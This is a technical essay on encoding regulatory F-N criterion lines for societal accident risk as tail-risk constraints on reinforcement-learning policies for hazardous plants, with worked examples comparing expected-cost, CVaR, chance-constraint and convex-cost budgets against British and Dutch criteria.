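# Encoding societal F-N criterion lines as tail-risk limits on learned policies

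## Accident curves, criterion lines and constrained policies

An F-N criterion line sets, for every number N, the highest tolerated yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Regulators judge dams, chemical plants and transport systems against such lines because a single accident in any of them can kill a great many people, and the average number of deaths per year does not show this.

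Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When the program is meant to control something dangerous, researchers usually limit the harm it may cause, most often the average harm. Encoding a criterion line replaces the limit on average harm with several limits that must all hold at once, each for a different size of accident. The engineers who draw criterion lines and the researchers who train programs under limits have had little contact, so most of the connection between their work has to be derived from the definitions each group uses.

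### From a list of accidents to an F-N curve

An F-N curve starts as a list of things that could go wrong, each with a yearly frequency and a number of deaths. The figures come either from historical accident data or from a probabilistic model of the installation, as PSI's *Accident Risk Assessment* explains (PSI is the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre). History tends to run out where the accidents are largest. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a proposal to the International Maritime Organization on assessing the risks of shipping, has a paragraph on this: analysts should not discard catastrophic events because they are extremely rare and have left no data. (IACS is the association of the societies that certify ships.)

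This table lists invented accident frequencies for a chemical plant. The column f(n) gives the frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people, and F(n) gives the frequency of accidents that kill n or more.

| Scenario | Deaths, n | f(n) per year | F(n) per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle strikes a worker | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02621 |
| Tank fire | 3 | 0.005 | 0.00621 |
| Flash fire | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00121 |
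| Toxic cloud crosses a road | 40 | 0.0002 | 0.00021 |
| Toxic cloud reaches a town | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Each entry in the last column, F(N), is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that kill N or more people. Only one scenario kills 200, so F(200) is 0.00001. Two scenarios kill 40 or more, so F(40) is 0.0002 + 0.00001 = 0.00021, and so on up to F(1), the frequency of fatal accidents of any size. This plant has a fatal accident about once in 38 years, and one that kills ten or more about once in 830.

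These values form a staircase when plotted against n. F(n) is the same for every n from 4 to 10, because no scenario causes between four and nine deaths, and it drops just after 10. Engineers draw both axes on a logarithmic scale, since the frequencies here differ by a factor of more than two thousand and the deaths by a factor of two hundred.

Each point on the curve, F(n), gives the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths. The frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths is the drop between neighbouring points, f(n) = F(n) − F(n+1). At n = 3, F is 0.00621 per year, of which accidents with exactly three deaths account for 0.005 and larger accidents account for the rest.

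The notation can also be confusing. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, uses F_N(n) for the probability of n deaths *or fewer*, so its curve is 1 − F_N(n), which is also a probability rather than a frequency. For rare accidents the two are nearly equal. If accidents arrive independently at a rate of 0.00121 a year, the probability of at least one in a year is about 0.001209. For common accidents they can differ widely, because a frequency can be three a year but a probability can't exceed 1.

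The curve also contains the average. Multiply each scenario's deaths by its frequency and add up the products, and the plant's expected deaths come to 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.055 a year. The same number comes from adding up the heights of the curve:

1·f(1) + 2·f(2) + 3·f(3) + … = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

The two sides are equal because an accident with ten deaths contributes its frequency only to the terms F(1) through F(10). It is therefore counted ten times on the right, which is also its weight on the left. For the plant, the right-hand side has one term of 0.02621, two of 0.00621, seven of 0.00121, thirty of 0.00021 and 160 of 0.00001, which again add up to 0.055.

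TU Delft describes this geometrically, with expected deaths equal to the area under the curve, but this holds only on linear axes. On logarithmic axes, the section from 41 to 200 deaths takes up almost a third of the width of the plant's curve, yet it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the expected deaths.

### The criterion line and its slope

A criterion line is a second curve on the same axes, usually of the form

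C(n) = C/n^α

The constant C is the tolerated frequency of accidents with at least one death, and the exponent α sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as accidents grow. Taking logarithms gives log C(n) = log C − α log n, a straight line with slope −α. An activity passes if F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023), a short summary of objections to such lines, reduces the test to one number, the largest value of F(n)/C(n) at any n, which must be 1 or less for the activity to pass.

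With a slope of minus one, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* points out that frequency times deaths is then the same at every point on the line. Engineers call such a line risk-neutral. With a slope of minus two, accidents with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls this risk-averse and traces it to the public's aversion to large death tolls, since people may judge the loss of a thousand lives in one explosion differently from a thousand separate deaths in traffic. Countries and industries have chosen different heights and slopes, and some add a cut-off beyond which the line no longer applies.

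For the invented plant, take C = 0.03 and try both slopes.

| n | F(n) | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02621 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.00621 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.00121 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 40 | 0.00021 | 0.00075 | 0.000019 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 0.00000075 |

The plant passes comfortably under the shallower line. Under the steeper one it fails at every size except the first, and the worst breach is at 200 deaths, where the curve is about thirteen times too high. That accident supplies less than 4 per cent of the plant's expected deaths. (Five checks are enough here. Between two scenario sizes the staircase is flat while the line keeps falling, so the two come closest at the right-hand end of each step.)

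All of this concerns societal risk, the risk of accidents as society experiences them. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person dies from the activity in a year. TU Delft illustrates the difference with a car whose technical fault kills with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per car per year. If a thousand people own the car, a death occurs about once a century. If ten million own it, about a hundred people die every year, though each owner's risk is unchanged. Where everyone exposed runs the same risk, expected deaths are the individual risk times the number of people. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, call this quantity the potential loss of life.

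In the car example the deaths come one at a time, but a single accident can also kill many people. Suppose a thousand people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident there. Expected deaths are 0.001 a year. The plant could kill one resident every thousand years, or all thousand together once in a million years. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, but F(1000) is zero in the first and one in a million per year in the second.

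### Policies, costs and budgets

Suppose a learned program runs the plant. At each moment it reads the temperatures, pressures and wind, which together make up the *state*, and chooses an *action*, such as slowing the feed or opening a valve. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy may choose at random. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, here a year of operation. Training runs many episodes, normally in simulation, and adjusts the policy to increase the total *reward* per episode, such as tonnes of product.

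Harm gets its own tally. In this literature *cost* means any quantity the designer wants to limit, and it has nothing to do with money unless the designer chooses money. Here it is deaths. An *expected-cost budget* is an upper limit d on the average total cost that a policy incurs, with the average taken over all the episodes that chance could produce. Put reward, costs and budgets together and the result is a *constrained Markov decision process*:

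maximise the expected total reward, subject to (expected total of cost i) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The formalism has always allowed any number of costs, m, each with its own budget, which is useful for writing a criterion line as a list of limits.

The standard definition needs one change before it can be compared with an F-N curve, because it usually *discounts* later costs. Kushwaha and colleagues, like most of the field, multiply a cost incurred t steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ is typically a little below 1. If the cost is the number of deaths, a death in December would then count for less than one in January. A yearly frequency counts both equally, so the cost has to be an undiscounted count.

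Researchers limit average cost mostly because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this constraint is popular because it closely fits how the field already represents reward. Expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as expected total reward, so a method that estimates one can estimate the other. Kushwaha and colleagues assume expected-cost limits throughout their survey unless they specify another kind. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) lists five well-known training methods, all of which limit expected cumulative cost, and observes that an average does not show how the cost is distributed across episodes. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey written from a control theory perspective, Wang and Chapman (2021) say that a key limitation of planning by averages is that it ignores everything about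 the distribution of cost except its mean.

### Three limits on the bad end of the distribution

There are established alternatives, and three of them come up constantly. They are easiest to keep apart on one set of numbers. Suppose a policy (a far more dangerous one than anyone would license) runs for 100 simulated years with these results:

| Deaths in the episode | Number of episodes |
|---|---|
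| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 |

The total is 71 deaths, so the average is 0.71 per episode. An expected-cost budget of 1 would let this policy through.

A *chance constraint* caps the probability that a random total reaches a threshold. The policy meets the constraint "five or more deaths in at most 5 per cent of episodes", since four of the hundred episodes have that many deaths, but it breaks the constraint "fifty or more deaths in at most 0.5 per cent of episodes". A related version caps the probability that the system ever leaves a set of safe states during an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares that version with the expected-cost budget and finds that a suitably chosen budget can guarantee it, but that the two are not equivalent.

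*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, takes a probability and gives the smallest amount of harm that the total exceeds with no more than that probability. At 5 per cent, VaR here is 1 death, because the four episodes that exceed 1 death are within the 5 per cent limit, but the ten that exceed 0 are not. A cap on VaR is therefore a chance constraint in another form, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) treats it as a bound on the probability that cumulative cost exceeds a threshold.

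*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average harm in a stated worst fraction of cases. The worst 5 per cent of this table is five episodes, with 50, 5, 5, 5 and 1 deaths, which average 13.2. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same fraction, because it averages cases that are all at least as bad as the VaR, so a cap on CVaR also caps VaR. The Cantelli paper notes that people in finance often prefer CVaR for that reason and because it is easier to compute with.

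If the worst episode causes 500 deaths instead of 50, the share of episodes with five or more deaths stays at 4 per cent and VaR at 5 per cent stays at 1, but CVaR rises from 13.2 to 103.2. The average also rises, from 0.71 to 5.21, though it would rise by the same amount if the extra 450 deaths occurred one at a time in 450 separate accidents.

The notation for CVaR also varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), which puts a CVaR limit on undiscounted episode cost, defines CVaR at level α as the average over the worst 1 − α of episodes, while Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the average over the worst α per cent. A level of 95 per cent under the first definition therefore corresponds to 5 per cent under the second. Since α is also the exponent of the criterion line, it is safer to state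 the fraction in words.

The units also differ, because the table counts deaths per episode and an F-N curve counts accidents by size. An episode with five deaths may have had one accident that killed five people or five accidents that killed one each. A chance constraint on the episode total treats these cases alike, but only the accident that killed five adds to F(5) on an F-N curve.

If an episode lasts a year and cost counts deaths, the expected cost of a policy is its expected number of deaths per year. By the identity above, that is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … for the plant under that policy. The usual budget caps only this sum, whereas a criterion line caps each term separately, at C(1), C(2), C(3) and so on. The problem is to keep a policy under the whole line using a training method built to limit averages.

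## What one limit on average harm can and cannot express

In its chapter on safety standards, TU Delft compares two systems. One has a 0.01 probability of failing each year and kills one person when it fails, while the other has a 0.0001 probability and kills a hundred. Each averages 0.01 deaths a year, so any limit on expected deaths that allows one also allows the other.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a random quantity strays from its average, does separate them. If a system fails with probability p and every failure kills exactly N people, the variance of the yearly death toll is p(1 − p)N², and the standard deviation is the square root of that. It comes to about 0.1 for the one-death system and 1.0 for the hundred-death system. (TU Delft prints 0.1000 for the hundred-death system, because its formula has N where N² belongs. The misprint removes the tenfold difference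 that the example is meant to illustrate.)

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the average number of deaths plus three standard deviations, and TU Delft uses the example to explain this rule. The one-death system scores 0.31 and the hundred-death system scores 3.01. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for less spread in losses when the average stays the same. People who prefer the one-death system are catastrophe-averse in this sense, and a limit on expected deaths alone cannot express their preference.

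Dutch policy has contained both attitudes at once. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, points out that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences value deaths linearly, so a hundred deaths count a hundred times as much as one, while the criteria for industrial plants are averse to large death tolls. The industrial line is 10⁻³/n², with a slope of minus two. The one-death system exceeds this line by a factor of ten, and the hundred-death system exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. In a flood analysis, the expected deaths from the two systems would have the same value.

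A limit on the average can even favour the more dangerous policy. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car with two roads to its goal. One road has the lower average cost but a longer tail of very costly trips, so a limit on the average favours it even if the designer wants to avoid very costly trips. The same can happen with TU Delft's systems. Reducing the accident frequency of the hundred-death system by a tenth lowers its average to 0.009, so a limit of 0.0095 admits it and excludes the one-death system. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness "expectation myopia" because a policy can offset rare catastrophes against a large number of safe runs.

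### The line that a budget on deaths guarantees

A budget on deaths does still limit large accidents, because each one uses up so much of it. Suppose a policy meets a budget of d expected deaths a year, and pick any accident size n. Ignore all accidents that kill fewer than n people. The remaining ones happen F(n) times a year and kill at least n people each, so they account for at least n·F(n) expected deaths. That can't be more than the total, and therefore

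n·F(n) ≤ expected deaths ≤ d, which gives F(n) ≤ d/n

This is Markov's inequality, applied to frequencies instead of probabilities. The right-hand side is a criterion line with slope minus one and C = d. The budget cannot guarantee anything lower. For example, with d = 0.01, the one-death system touches the line 0.01/n at n = 1, and the hundred-death system does so at n = 100.

Jung and colleagues write that a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee a target probability for the event that total cost exceeds a threshold. This is right for the budgets they consider, which equal the threshold, because Markov's inequality then shows only that the probability is at most 1. If the designer instead sets the budget at a hundredth of the threshold, the inequality shows that the probability is at most 1 per cent. A limit on expected cost can therefore provide the guarantee, but the budget may have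 to be far below what the system could safely use.

Markov's inequality also holds when an accident's death toll is uncertain, so no amount of uncertainty can push a system over the line 0.01/n as long as its average stays at 0.01 deaths a year. Steeper lines don't have this property. Jonkman (2007), in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, showed that such uncertainty leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged but alters the standard deviation, and so can affect whether a system complies with a quadratic line. Suppose that the failure with a hundred deaths actually kills either nobody or 200 people, with equal chances. The average is still 0.01 a year, and F(200) is now 0.00005, which is exactly what the line 0.01/n allows at 200 deaths. The steeper line 1/n² also allows 0.0001 at a hundred deaths, but only 0.000025 at 200, so a system that just complied with it when the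 toll was certain now exceeds it by a factor of two.

The converse question is how many deaths a policy can average while staying under the line C/n. Expected deaths are the sum of the heights of the F-N curve, so the most they can be is

C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows slowly but without bound, so the line limits the average only when combined with a cut-off on the number of people who can be harmed. If only 1,000 people are ever within reach of an accident, the sum stops at 1/1,000 and comes to 7.49, so a policy under the line can average up to about 7.5C.

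A designer who wants to replace a line of slope minus one with a budget on average deaths has to choose C, 7.5C or a value between them. A budget of C guarantees that a policy meets the line, but it also excludes some policies that comply. The invented chemical plant lies under 0.03/n at every size but averages 0.055 deaths a year, so a budget of 0.03 would exclude it. A budget of 7.5C excludes no compliant policy, but it allows some whose accidents of a given size are 7.5 times as frequent as the line allows.

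Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has made this substitution in practice. Under HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide*, a single major industrial activity should cause 50 or more deaths less than once in 5,000 years. A line with a slope of minus one through that point has C = 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, and a plant whose risk follows it up to 1,000 deaths averages 0.075 deaths a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since replaced or dropped, uses the same point and slope. It puts the boundary of "uncomfortably high" societal risk at 75,000, which matches 0.075 a year if the unit is deaths per million years.

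The guidance also sets a lower boundary, below which the risk is broadly acceptable, and assumes that it is two orders of magnitude lower. It gives 520 for this boundary, although a hundredth of 75,000 is 750. A line a hundred times lower does give 520 if it stops at 100 deaths instead of 1,000, because the sum of fractions is then 5.19. Even an unstated cut-off therefore affects the size of a budget.

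The invented plant scores 55,000 in the same unit, well below the upper boundary. But its F-N curve lies above 0.01/n at one, three and ten deaths, and accidents that kill at least one person are 2.6 times as frequent as the line allows. The score stays below the boundary because the plant's large accidents are rarer than the line requires.

### Where the line is steeper

With a slope of minus two, the substitution stops working. Take the Dutch industrial line, 10⁻³/n², and suppose again that no accident can kill more than 1,000 people. A policy lying exactly on the line averages

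0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.00164 deaths a year

A budget d guarantees the line only if d/n is at most 0.001/n² for every n up to 1,000, which means d ≤ 0.001/n. This limit is strictest at n = 1,000, where d can be at most 0.000001. That is about 1,600 times smaller than the average harm the line allows.

A budget of one death per million years would allow a plant a single-death accident only once in a million years, although the F-N line allows one every thousand years. An operator might be able to meet that budget only by closing the plant. Raising the budget to 0.00164 deaths per year would admit every policy that complies with the line, but it would also admit a policy whose only accidents kill 1,000 people and happen 1.64 times per million years. The line allows such an accident once per billion years, so this policy would exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,600.

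The guarantee from a budget on average harm falls with a slope of minus one, while the criterion line falls with a slope of minus two. A budget tight enough for the largest accidents is therefore much too tight for small ones. This mismatch grows with the cut-off, so if the largest possible accident kills ten times as many people, the mismatch is about ten times as large.

### Charging more for larger accidents

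A good reply to this is to keep the single budget and change the cost. A constrained Markov decision process doesn't require cost to be the number of deaths. The designer could assign a cost of N² to an accident that kills N people, so that an accident with 100 deaths has 10,000 times the cost of an accident with one. A cost like this is *convex*, meaning that each further death adds more than the one before.

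Markov's argument works as before. Write E[N^α] for the expected yearly total of N^α over all accidents. Accidents that kill n or more people happen F(n) times a year, and each adds at least n^α to that total, so n^α·F(n) ≤ E[N^α]. A budget E[N^α] ≤ C therefore guarantees F(n) ≤ C/n^α for every n, which is the whole criterion line, and the designer can choose its slope through α. The program still has to limit only one expected total, so an existing training method for limiting averages can handle it.

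Chemingui and colleagues write tail-sensitive limits in a similar form, E[h(C)] ≤ ε, where C here is the total cost of an episode and h is a function the designer chooses, such as a smoothed threshold or a penalty that rises as a power of the cost. For a criterion line, the power has to apply to each accident before the costs are added, because squaring the episode's total would give 25 for five accidents that kill one person each, the same as for one accident that kills five. They also warn that direct estimates of E[h(C)] from simulated runs have high variance when violations are rare. A 10,000-year simulation of the hundred-death system, for example, has a 37 per cent chance of containing no accident, in which case the estimated cost is zero.

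The convex budget has a gap of its own, though a much smaller one. A policy that lies exactly on the line C/n² is tolerable by definition. Its expected total of squared deaths follows from the heights of the F-N curve, much as expected deaths do, except that the height at n now counts 2n − 1 times, because n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1:

E[N²] = F(1) + 3·F(2) + 5·F(3) + … = C × (1 + 3/4 + 5/9 + …) ≈ 13.3C

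with the sum again stopping at 1,000 deaths. The budget that guarantees the line is C, so this policy is over budget by a factor of 13. To pass, it would have to make accidents of every size 13 times rarer than the regulator asks.

Raising the limit on average harm to 13.3C allows every tolerable policy, but it also lets a policy offset more large accidents with fewer small ones. For a policy on the criterion line, accidents with fewer than ten deaths contribute 3.3C to the total and accidents with 1,000 deaths contribute C. If training eliminates all the accidents with fewer than ten deaths, the policy can have 4.3 times as many accidents with 1,000 deaths as the line allows without changing the total. This breaches the criterion line, although an operator might call it a fair trade and there is a case in decision theory for allowing it.

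No other cost function would close the gap. Let h(k) be the cost of an accident with k deaths, and let the budget be 1. A policy whose only accidents kill k people meets the budget if they happen at most 1/h(k) times a year. The budget guarantees the line only if 1/h(k) is at most C/k² for every k, so h(k) must be at least k²/C. A budget of C on squared deaths is therefore the least strict single budget that guarantees the line, and any other cost function that guarantees it will exclude at least as many tolerable policies.

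The table gives the gap for several values of the largest possible accident. Each entry is the budget needed to admit every policy under the line, divided by the budget needed to guarantee that a policy stays under the line.

| Most deaths in one accident | Budget on deaths, slope −1 | Budget on deaths, slope −2 | Budget on squared deaths, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 15 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 163 | 8.7 |
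| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1,644 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 16,448 | 17.9 |

These are worst cases over every possible pattern of accidents, and a real plant can produce only some of those patterns. If nearly all the danger comes from one kind of accident with a known death toll, a single limit on its frequency is enough. A limit on average harm can allow violations of the F-N line when a policy can shift risk between accidents of different sizes.

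The largest ratio F(n)/C(n), the one-number test in the summary of Evans and Verlander's criticism, matches the criterion line exactly. But it is the largest of many averages, one for each accident size, rather than an average that a single budget could limit, so capping it means capping F(n) at every size.

### The Risk Integral

HSE has also used a convex measure, the Risk Integral, which multiplies the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths raised to the power 1.4 and adds up the results. The exponent follows I. L. Hirst's 1998 work on weighted indicators of risk. With this exponent, an accident with a hundred deaths counts about 631 times as much as an accident with one, so the hundred-death system scores 6.3 times as high as the one-death system.

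For the invented plant, the exponent decides which accidents dominate the total:

| Deaths in the accident | Share of total, exponent 1 | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 17% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 21% | 11% |
| 40 | 15% | 29% | 36% |
| 200 | 4% | 14% | 45% |

HSE puts the upper boundary for the Risk Integral at about 500,000. A plant whose F-N curve follows the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths scores about 520,000 per million years with an exponent of 1.4, so this boundary too appears to come from the average that the line permits. It is a loose limit, because by Markov's inequality a score of 500,000 still allows accidents with 50 or more deaths about ten times as often as HSE's criterion of once in 5,000 years. The boundary of 75,000 on expected deaths allows them 7.5 times as often. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the Risk Integral boundary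 is the stricter of the two, allowing about three times the line's frequency, while the boundary on expected deaths still allows 7.5 times.

HSE later preferred plain expected deaths because research had questioned *scale aversion*, the practice of giving large accidents extra weight beyond their number of deaths. Its calculation tools still produced both figures. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an account of HSE's work on planning near hazardous sites, lists more practical objections to weighted integrals. One is that an exponent above 1 could lead to inconsistent decisions if people use "salami slicing" tactics. With an exponent of 1.4, an accident that kills a hundred people scores 631, but ten groups of ten people, assessed separately, score a total of only 251. A developer could therefore lower the apparent risk of a housing estate by applying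 for permission a few houses at a time, though a single explosion would still reach all of them.

The other objection is that estimates for the largest accidents are so uncertain that they reduce accuracy. Doubling the estimated deaths in one accident doubles its contribution to expected deaths, but multiplies its contribution to the Risk Integral by 2.6 and to a squared total by four. O'Donnell finds expected deaths easy to understand but less informative than an F-N curve. He sees no significant disadvantages in the curve, apart from some concern that it is not a disutility function.

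*QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) describes a rougher version of the Risk Integral, which HSE calls ARICOMAH. It requires only the greatest number of people an accident could harm and the frequency of that worst case, and it estimates the frequencies of smaller accidents by assuming that the F-N curve has a slope of minus one. A full F-N curve needs far more input, with 51 scenarios for the paper's example of a chlorine installation. But for large accidents that spread in one direction, as a gas cloud does in the wind, ARICOMAH consistently overestimates the frequency of the worst case, and the error grows with the number of people harmed.

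Fowler and colleagues accept this in a tool for screening and ranking sites, where the absolute value matters little, but recommend a more accurate method for comparing ways to reduce risk. A budget for training a policy also needs that accuracy, because the program compares the estimated total with a fixed number. The score also assumes the slope of the curve in advance, so it cannot reflect the change in shape when a policy replaces many small accidents with a few large ones.

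## Choosing the line: its height, slope and cut-off

To train a policy under a criterion line, a designer has to choose a point that fixes the line's height, a slope, a range of accident sizes, and the unit, such as a site or a company, whose accidents count against the line. Regulators have made these choices very differently. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, compared the criteria for ships with those of seven other industries and transport modes and found more differences than similarities.

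Britain and the Netherlands have both published figures for chemical sites. If the British line has a slope of minus one, it allows accidents with ten or more deaths 100 times as often as the Dutch line does, and accidents with 1,000 or more deaths 10,000 times as often.

### The anchor point

The British figure of 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which describes how the regulator makes decisions. HSE based the figure on the risk to people living around the industrial installations at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed reports on that risk, and after some improvements to the installations, ministers judged the risk only just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

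So the number reflects what one government was willing to tolerate in one place. HSE acknowledges this and warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A policy that operates a dam's spillway gates would need its own anchor point.

A single point doesn't determine a slope, and for other numbers of deaths *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* only refers the reader to a discussion of ways to extrapolate. HSE later assumed a slope of minus one in its guidance on chemical sites, because Britain had adopted no societal criterion apart from that point. The table shows how much depends on this assumption.

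| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 or more | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 50 or more | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 200 or more | 0.00005 | 0.0000125 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |

The two lines cross at 50 deaths, so the steeper one, which engineers call risk-averse, is stricter above 50 but looser below. It would allow a fatal accident every two years instead of every hundred. A plant that followed the steeper line up to 1,000 deaths would average 0.82 deaths a year, eleven times the 0.075 under the shallower line.

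A designer can add aversion to large accidents without loosening any limit by bending the line at the anchor, so that its slope is minus one below 50 deaths and minus two above. Encoding a bent line as a list of separate limits is no harder than encoding a straight one.

### Where the line starts and stops

Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a policy rule on permits for hazardous sites in South Holland, defines the Dutch line by three points, with yearly frequencies of 10⁻⁵ for ten or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for a hundred or more and 10⁻⁹ for a thousand or more. These points lie on the line 10⁻³/n², where n is the minimum number of deaths.

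The line starts at ten deaths because Dutch rules define group risk as the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, so the value of 10⁻³ at one death is an extrapolation. The earlier calculation that put the one-death system a factor of ten above the line applies the formula correctly, but a Dutch authority wouldn't apply the line to that system.

A learned policy that killed nine people every month would satisfy the Dutch line, which starts at ten deaths per accident. The Dutch system blocks such a policy with a limit on individual risk. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of safety specialists, no home may stand where a person who was always present, outdoors and unprotected, would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident with dangerous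 substances. A designer who copies the group-risk line into a training problem has to copy the individual limit too, or extend the line down to one death.

The general formula in TU Delft's chapter on safety standards allows a cut-off at the upper end of the line, in deaths, in probability, or in both. A cut-off in deaths can mean that a larger accident is unacceptable at any frequency. HSE takes a similar view, writing that society rejects some risks because their "consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". In a training problem, this becomes C(n) = 0 beyond the cut-off. The policy can meet that limit only if such an accident is impossible, for example because the site never stores enough chlorine to cause one.

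A line can also end, as the three Dutch points do at 1,000 deaths. The limit still covers larger accidents, because an accident that kills 5,000 people also counts towards F(1,000). In effect, the line continues horizontally at its last value.

A cut-off in probability has the same shape, because the tolerated frequency falls to some floor and then stays there. The floor can account for most of the harm that the line permits. Suppose the line is 0.001/n and an accident can kill up to 10,000 people. If the line keeps falling up to 10,000 deaths, a policy beneath it can average at most 0.0098 deaths a year. If it levels off at 100 deaths, where its value is 0.00001, the maximum is 0.104, nearly all of it from accidents with more than 100 deaths. The floor therefore raises the maximum expected deaths more than tenfold. The reason for having one is that nobody can estimate frequencies of one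 in a billion with any confidence.

### The unit that the line applies to

HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity". This can be everything that one company makes and stores at one location, a whole cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The Dutch line applies to a facility. For transport routes, Provincie Zuid-Holland uses a line ten times higher but applies it to each kilometre.

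Because of this, the British criterion is sometimes stricter than the Dutch rule. For accidents with 50 or more deaths, the Dutch line allows a facility 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 1/500 of the British limit. It allows a route 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year per kilometre. A 50-kilometre railway that used its full allowance would have one such accident in 5,000 years, which is exactly the British limit. On a longer railway, the British criterion is stricter for accidents of this size.

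When the calculation covers a fixed length of route, buildings outside a plan can decide its result. *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (den Breejen, 2025), an article by an adviser at the Dutch consultancy DGMR, describes the calculation for new buildings near a railway or pipeline, which covers a kilometre of the route on either side of the plan. A typical small plan takes up 4 per cent or less of the area considered, so a large building 500 metres away can decide whether the result is high. Den Breejen has seen cases where local policy prescribed protective construction for a new building even though it was shielded by an existing one that had never needed such measures itself.

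A learned policy can be in the same position as the small plan. Suppose it controls one unit of a chemical site, and the rest of the site already causes accidents with n or more deaths at a frequency F₀(n). Frequencies of separate accidents add up, so the policy's own limit is

F(n) ≤ C(n) − F₀(n)

If the rest of the site is already over the line at some n, the right-hand side is negative and no policy can comply. The designer has to check for this before training, since an algorithm trained against an impossible limit may lose all its reward and still not meet the limit.

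The line also has to match the kind of curve that the designer compares with it. For dams, according to the abstract of *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk, but the US Bureau of Reclamation chose f-N charts. With a small f, the chart shows frequencies that are not cumulative. Suppose a dam can fail in ten ways, each with a yearly frequency of 10⁻⁵ and each killing 100 people, and the limit at 100 deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Ten separate points on an f-N chart would all lie below the limit, whereas F(100) is 10⁻⁴, twice the limit. (The letters are not a reliable guide. Dutch documents write "fN-curve" for the cumulative kind.)

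### From a national rule to 10⁻³/n²

The Dutch line is unusual in having a published derivation, which TU Delft sets out. It starts from the flood committee's rule about the average plus three standard deviations, applied to all the deaths that an activity causes in the whole country in a year:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the average of N and σ(N) is its standard deviation. A larger k means more aversion to large accidents, and the committee's rule has k = 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and whether people benefit from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

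TU Delft states the result for a single site without the algebra, which is short. Suppose the country has N_A sites that fail independently, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills exactly n people. The variances of the single sites add up to N_A·p(1 − p)·n², and since p is tiny, the national standard deviation is practically n√(N_A·p). Leave out the expected deaths for the moment. The rule then becomes

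k·n·√(N_A·p) ≤ 100β

Dividing by k·n·√N_A and squaring both sides gives

p ≤ C/n², where C = (100β/(k√N_A))²

The slope is minus two because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of deaths but only with the square root of the probability. If an accident kills ten times as many people, its probability has to be a hundred times lower to keep the standard deviation the same. If the committee had limited only the average, the same steps would have given p ≤ 100β/(N_A·n), a line with a slope of minus one.

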